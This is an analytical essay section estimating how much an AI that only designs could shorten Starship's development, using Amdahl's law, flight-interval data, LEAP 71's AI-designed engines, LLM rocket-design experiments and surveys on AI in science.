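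Falcon 1 shows how much the time between flights can depend on the correction required. SpaceX took about a year to fly again after the first failure and about 17 months after the second, when it also introduced a new engine. After the third, it needed only eight weeks because it already had parts on hand and only had to change the timing. The company was no more able to afford a loss in 2008 than before, so the shorter gap came from the smaller redesign and the supply of hardware.

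The Starship intervals loosely fit this pattern, with SpaceX generally flying sooner when it has less to correct. By the usual public count of successes and failures, the next launch came an average of 110 days after a failure and 84 days after a success. The average after a success falls to 66 days if the interval for the change to V3 is excluded. Fourteen intervals are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference, and two waits for licences and the explosion of a ship distort it.

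Tolerance for losing vehicles probably matters more than design skill in deciding whether an organisation builds and flies spare vehicles. That would explain most of the contrast between Starship and SLS. Within a programme that already accepts losses, the evidence suggests that tolerance is no longer the main factor. Production, pad work and fixing faults took up most of the time between Starship flights, and licensing took up much less. SpaceX has not published the dates on which it finished each new drawing, part and pad repair, which would show how much of that time went to design and how much to physical work.

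## What an AI that only designs would change

How much an AI that only designs could speed up Starship depends largely on that unpublished split between design and physical work. If the AI designed instantly and far better than any human team, while people still did everything else, it could shorten the time between flights, reduce the number of flights needed, or both.

### Where it could help

The AI could look for faults that people don't have time to consider. The propellant slosh that ruined the second Falcon 1 flight was eleventh on a list of risks, and the AI could study the eleventh risk, or the thousandth, as carefully as the first. By tracing the pipes on Starliner's drawings, it probably could have noticed years earlier that two propulsion failures might leave the capsule unable to leave orbit. Someone would still have to decide which risks deserve extra weight, because a rocket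 with a remedy for every imaginable fault would be too heavy to carry much payload.

An AI can also save time in the factory by designing parts that are easier to make. Fraunhofer ILT, a German laser research institute, helped make a computer-designed *aerospike*, an engine whose exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell. The institute says that printing it in one piece shortened production and reduced the number of fasteners and possible leak paths. Leaking propellant contributed to several Starship losses, so fewer joints might prevent failures too. But workers may have to scrap the whole piece if one corner is bad.

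After a failure, an AI could rank the likely causes from the flight data within hours, whereas SpaceX took 90 days to finish its last report on the Flight 2 losses. Engineers might still need to confirm the cause on a test stand, as they did with the Flight 9 diffuser.

Licensing involves a lot of calculation and writing. If unfinished paperwork caused the 44-day wait before the wildlife review for Flight 2 began, an AI could have saved most of that time. It could also recalculate the danger to the public after every design change. But the FAA's staff, who were already overstretched in 2024, have to check what companies send, so the queue might get longer if every company could produce a new application overnight.

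### Where it could not

Welders still have to join the steel, and crews have to repair the pad after a launch. The AI can give them better instructions, but it can't make concrete set faster than the chemistry allows. Public comment periods and consultations between agencies also take time, however good the application is. Officials could shorten them, but that is a political decision. While an AI can estimate what a lost rocket would cost, someone with money and authority has to accept the loss.

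Faster design could even slow the factory down. An AI that improved the design every week would give managers a weekly reason to rebuild or scrap half-built ships. To avoid that, managers would probably have to save most improvements for the next block.

### How much shorter the interval could get

Suppose that design work takes up a share *d* of the critical path between two flights. If the interval is *T* days, design accounts for *d* × *T* of them and everything else for (1 − *d*) × *T*. Making design instantaneous removes only the first part, so flights can become more frequent by a factor of at most

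1 ÷ (1 − *d*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about computers that speed up only part of a calculation. If design becomes *s* times as fast instead of instantaneous, the factor is 1 ÷ (1 − *d* + *d* ÷ *s*).

| Design's share of the critical path | Speed-up if design is ten times as fast | Speed-up if design is instantaneous | Starship's 93-day average would become |
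|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 84 days |
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 74 days |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 47 days |
| 0.8 | 3.57 | 5 | 19 days |

The last column assumes instantaneous design. Unless design takes up most of the schedule, designing ten times faster would bring most of the possible gain. The real gain may be smaller than the formula gives, because other work done in parallel with design can end up delaying the launch.

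Nobody outside SpaceX knows *d*, the share of time between Starship flights spent waiting for design work, but the flight record gives some idea. Repairs after losses in flight and changes of version account for 56 per cent of the time between flights. If SpaceX was waiting for design work during a fifth of that 56 per cent, *d* is about 0.11 and the largest possible speed-up from faster design is 1.13 times. The limit rises to 1.39 times if it was waiting for half of that period, and to 2.3 times if it was waiting for all of it.

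The three intervals in which SpaceX had little to correct averaged about 44 days, which implies a similar ceiling of 2.1. To go much faster, SpaceX would need a rocket that is quicker to build or a pad that is quicker to repair. An AI could help design both, but SpaceX would benefit only after people had built them.

### How many flights it could save

Starship took 1,257 days from its first flight to reach orbit on Flight 14. That is 13 intervals, averaging just under 97 days. Reaching orbit on Flight 7 would have taken six intervals, or about 580 days at the same average. Savings on the number of intervals and on their length multiply:

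| Change | Days from first flight to orbit | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,257 | – |
| Instantaneous design, with *d* = 0.2 | 1,006 | 1.25 |
| Orbit on Flight 7 | 580 | 2.2 |
| Both | 464 | 2.7 |

Flight 7 is a demanding but reasonable target. SpaceX had already relit a ship's engine in space on Flight 6. Flight 7 actually launched on day 637, but SpaceX lost the ship.

An AI could have gotten Starship to orbit sooner by preventing failures. Five flights before Flight 14 usually count as failures, and the intervals after them add up to 551 days. Without those flights and intervals, Starship would have reached orbit in 706 days, on its ninth flight. To get there on the seventh, SpaceX would also have had to skip two flights that succeeded. So an AI would need to make the ship work and also convince SpaceX that some of the tests were unnecessary.

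SpaceX's published causes suggest a smaller saving. The best guess is that more analysis of existing data would have prevented none of those five failures. On the reading most favourable to analysis, it would have prevented the failures of Flights 2 and 7 and saved 166 days. This excludes the first rocket, because SpaceX's explanation was too vague to classify. However, these estimates assume a good human team. A much better designer might find more faults, or choose a design that never had them.

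If SpaceX's rocket had reached orbit on its first flight and needed no later tests, the ten-year programme would have been about a third shorter. More than six and a half years had already passed between SpaceX's first presentation of the rocket and Flight 1. To save more time, an AI would also have to shorten the years in which SpaceX developed the engine, built the factory and launch site, and learned to land the ship.

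### What AI has designed so far

Some computer-designed rocket engines already work. LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, has a program called Noyron that turns requirements such as thrust and propellant into an engine design ready for 3D printing. Unlike a chatbot, Noyron relies on built-in physics and engineering rules. In June 2024 LEAP 71 fired a kerosene engine with 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to lift about half a tonne. AEL, which operates the test stand, confirmed this in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (2024). The aerospike that Fraunhofer ILT helped make had the same thrust and worked on its first firing.

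LEAP 71 later took two larger methane engines from specification to firing in less than three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. Davies reports that the company told TCT Magazine that Noyron's kerosene engines now work the first time and that it was close to the same result with methane.

Three weeks is remarkably fast, especially since it includes making the engines, but an engine needs much more testing after its first firing before a company can trust it in flight. CAS Space, a Chinese rocket company, has been qualifying an engine with more than 50 times the thrust of those methane engines. Xinhua's *Rocket engine to power China's reusable launch vehicle completes long-duration test* (2026) reports that one test ran the engine for 620 seconds, about 3.5 times as long as a flight requires. The company had fired this type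 of engine for more than 2,000 seconds in total and was still testing its reliability.

LEAP 71 is also moving to larger engines, including a 200-kilonewton aerospike that Aspire Space plans to use on the upper stage of its reusable rocket. Aspire Space (2026) announced in March that a company in Shanghai had printed the engine and that it would be fired later in the year. Its thrust is still less than a fifth of that of CAS Space's engine. Other organizations do much of the physical work on LEAP 71's designs. For the small aerospike, one company printed the engine, Fraunhofer ILT heat-treated it, and the University of Sheffield helped prepare it for the test.

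Researchers have also tried language models on complete rockets, though only small ones. Simonds (2025), in *LLMs for Engineering*, connected several models to a flight simulator and asked them to design rockets that would reach a given height or land at a chosen spot. The general models of early 2025 made good first designs but improved them less than a person with years of experience in university rocketry competitions did. In the landing task, the best general model scored 72 out of 100 and the person scored 92. Simonds then trained a small model for the task by rewarding better designs. It scored 96 and landed a simulated rocket within 12 metres of the target.

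Today's general models are much stronger, so the older models' scores no longer matter much. It is more relevant that the small model needed about 3,000 simulated flights to beat the person, who had ten attempts. At the average interval between Starship flights, 3,000 real flights would take more than 750 years. This kind of training therefore needs a fast simulator, and the result can only be as good as the simulator. Simonds acknowledges that the simulator used here leaves out some complications of building a real rocket.

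A team at Carnegie Mellon University did build the rockets. Pak, Barkley and colleagues (2026), in *RocketSmith*, gave a language model access to design and simulation software, 3D-printed four rockets about a metre tall, and flew them near Pittsburgh on 3 May 2026. All four climbed steadily, which is what the AI had mainly checked in simulation, but only two came down fit to fly again:

| Rocket | Predicted height | Measured height | What happened after the climb |
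|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339 m | 276 m | Parachute charge fired about four seconds late, and the body broke |
| 2 | 334 m | Not measured | Body did not separate, and the rocket crashed with its parachute inside |
| 3 | 474 m | Not measured | Landed intact in a tree, then split when people retrieved it |
| 4 | 570 m | 479 m | Landed safely in a field |

Pak and colleagues traced the first failure to a mistake in the delay before the charge fired, which the builders set by drilling. The simulation did not cover that mistake. Both measured rockets also flew 15 to 20 per cent lower than predicted, which the team could find out only by flying them. If later flights show the same error, the team can correct its predictions for it.

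People did a lot of the work. They prepared the files for the printers, designed some of the parts and repaired cracks with epoxy. The most successful rocket had the most human involvement. Its main body took four days to print. The team says the system greatly reduced development time but gives no comparison with a team working without AI.

Less public evidence comes from inside large aerospace organisations. In 2023 NASA described how Ryan McClelland, an engineer at its Goddard Space Flight Center, used commercial AI software to design lightweight brackets and mounts. He could have a prototype part in as little as a week, but people still had to check that the software had not made anything too thin. A bracket is a good first job for such software because engineers can specify its loads and test it cheaply, which they can't do for a booster flipping over in the exhaust of another stage.

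### What limits the returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lists five factors that limit what greater intelligence can speed up: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the complexity of some systems, constraints imposed by people, and the laws of physics. Rocket engineers face all five. For example, SpaceX had no data on the conditions that broke the Flight 9 diffuser until the rocket flew.

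Amodei still expected AI to speed up progress in biology about tenfold, partly because he thought it would gradually find ways around many of the limits. But he was describing an AI that can direct laboratory equipment and robots, so his estimate does not apply directly to one that only designs.

A tenfold speed-up would have taken Starship from its first flight to orbit in about 126 days. At 44 days between flights, SpaceX would have had to reach orbit on about the fourth flight. That is conceivable, since Vulcan and New Glenn reached orbit on their first flights, although neither has a reusable upper stage. But it would have required fewer flights as well as much shorter intervals between them, and the 126 days exclude the years before the first flight.

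Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University are more sceptical. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform society because companies, institutions and laws have to adapt to it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, written with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra summarises their argument that developers have to test some products in the real world to discover how they fail, which takes time, and that people may not want to be test subjects.

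That describes rocket testing well, especially for crewed vehicles. The argument about slow adoption fits SpaceX less well, because the company already changes its rocket after almost every flight. It could start using a better designer almost immediately. NASA would probably take longer, because it would have to decide how much its reviewers could rely on an AI's calculations.

Other writers think that a sufficiently capable designer would need very few experiments. In *That Alien Message* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people extract very little of the information in what they observe. He imagined a superintelligence that would hypothesize general relativity after seeing three video frames of a falling apple. A commenter on Amodei's essay, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubted that anyone could be confident that most of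 the bottlenecks Amodei describes are unavoidable.

Some rocket failures support this view. SpaceX could have used a short calculation to predict the leftover thrust that ruined the third Falcon 1. A good designer can also avoid a fault without predicting it. A ship with fewer joints, stiffer pipes and larger vents might have survived Flight 7 even if nobody had foreseen the vibration.

An AI can't work out a number that nobody has measured if the existing data fit several values equally well. Even if it reasoned perfectly from the drawings, it could misjudge how hard a fuel pipe would shake, because the drawings don't give the pipe's damping. But it could notice that the damping matters and ask a technician to measure it by shaking the pipe in the factory. A much stronger designer would therefore probably replace many test flights with cheap ground tests, and a smaller number with calculation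 alone.

Ground tests could not replace every flight, because no existing test stand could have reproduced the conditions that damaged the Flight 12 booster. An AI designer also cannot know that someone will damage a particular nitrogen bottle, although it can choose one that is easier to inspect.

### More ideas than tests

Many scientists already say AI is giving them more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Forty-one per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk.

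About 44 per cent of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as experiments or data collection. The survey drew on online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users, according to Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. A growing backlog of untested ideas also does not mean that science is slowing down. If a laboratory goes from ten ideas and ten experiments a month to 30 ideas and 15 experiments, its backlog grows even though it is testing more.

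The need for physical experiments and data collection seems to be a greater constraint in fields closer to rocketry. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of all respondents named it as their main constraint, rising to almost a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Checking the AI's work also takes time, and for a rocket the final check may be a launch. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of the time they saved on checking.

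Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) presents scenarios, rather than forecasts, of how far AI could increase research output. In statistics and computer science, present AI could roughly double output, and automating every non-physical step could raise it by up to 15 or 16 times. If research were a simple sequence of tasks, a sixteenfold gain would mean that AI had taken over about 94 per cent of the critical path. That is plausible for work done almost entirely on computers, but SpaceX would find it hard to remove 94 per cent of the time between Starship flights.

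A rocket company with more ideas than it can test has to choose which ones to fly. SpaceX can test several on one flight, but if it changes too much and loses the ship, engineers may not know which change was responsible. An AI could help by choosing the tests engineers would learn the most from, which might be more useful than producing more designs.

### Can better odds replace risk tolerance?

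Cautious organisations might fly sooner if an AI made the first flight much more likely to succeed. Suppose a company will accept an expected loss (the chance of failure multiplied by its cost) of $100 million on a flight.

| Cost of a failure | Highest chance of failure the company will accept |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion | 1% |

Better design can make a flight acceptable without managers having to tolerate more risk. If a failure would cost $10 billion and the chance of one is 10 per cent, the company keeps the vehicle on the ground. It could fly if its managers accepted an expected loss ten times their current limit, or if an AI reduced the chance of failure to 1 per cent.

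But the managers have to believe the estimate. Demonstrating a failure rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300 flights without a failure, and avoiding that many flights is the reason for using an estimate. They could instead ask the AI to predict the results of 300 component tests before engineers run them. If every prediction is right, they can be equally confident that its error rate on tests of that kind is below about 1 per cent. This is good evidence about components, but much weaker evidence about a complete vehicle in untested conditions.

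The managers should also be careful about letting one AI both design and check a part. It could make the same mistaken assumption in both steps, much as Boeing's emulator had the same wrong thruster map as Starliner's software. A separate AI might help, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes.

Better information is also useless if managers discount it, as they discounted the warnings about Starliner's thrusters. A precise forecast from a trusted AI might have persuaded them to wait. But a reassuring forecast could give managers under schedule pressure an excuse to cancel a test.

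Analysis-first programmes could gain more than SpaceX from an AI that only designs, because they spend so much time on calculations, reviews and investigations. If an AI had instantly completed the two-year investigation of Orion's heat shield, and nothing else had delayed the mission, the gap between Artemis I and Artemis II could have fallen from 1,232 days to about 500. The saving would have been smaller in practice, because NASA also had other repairs to finish and a rocket to prepare.
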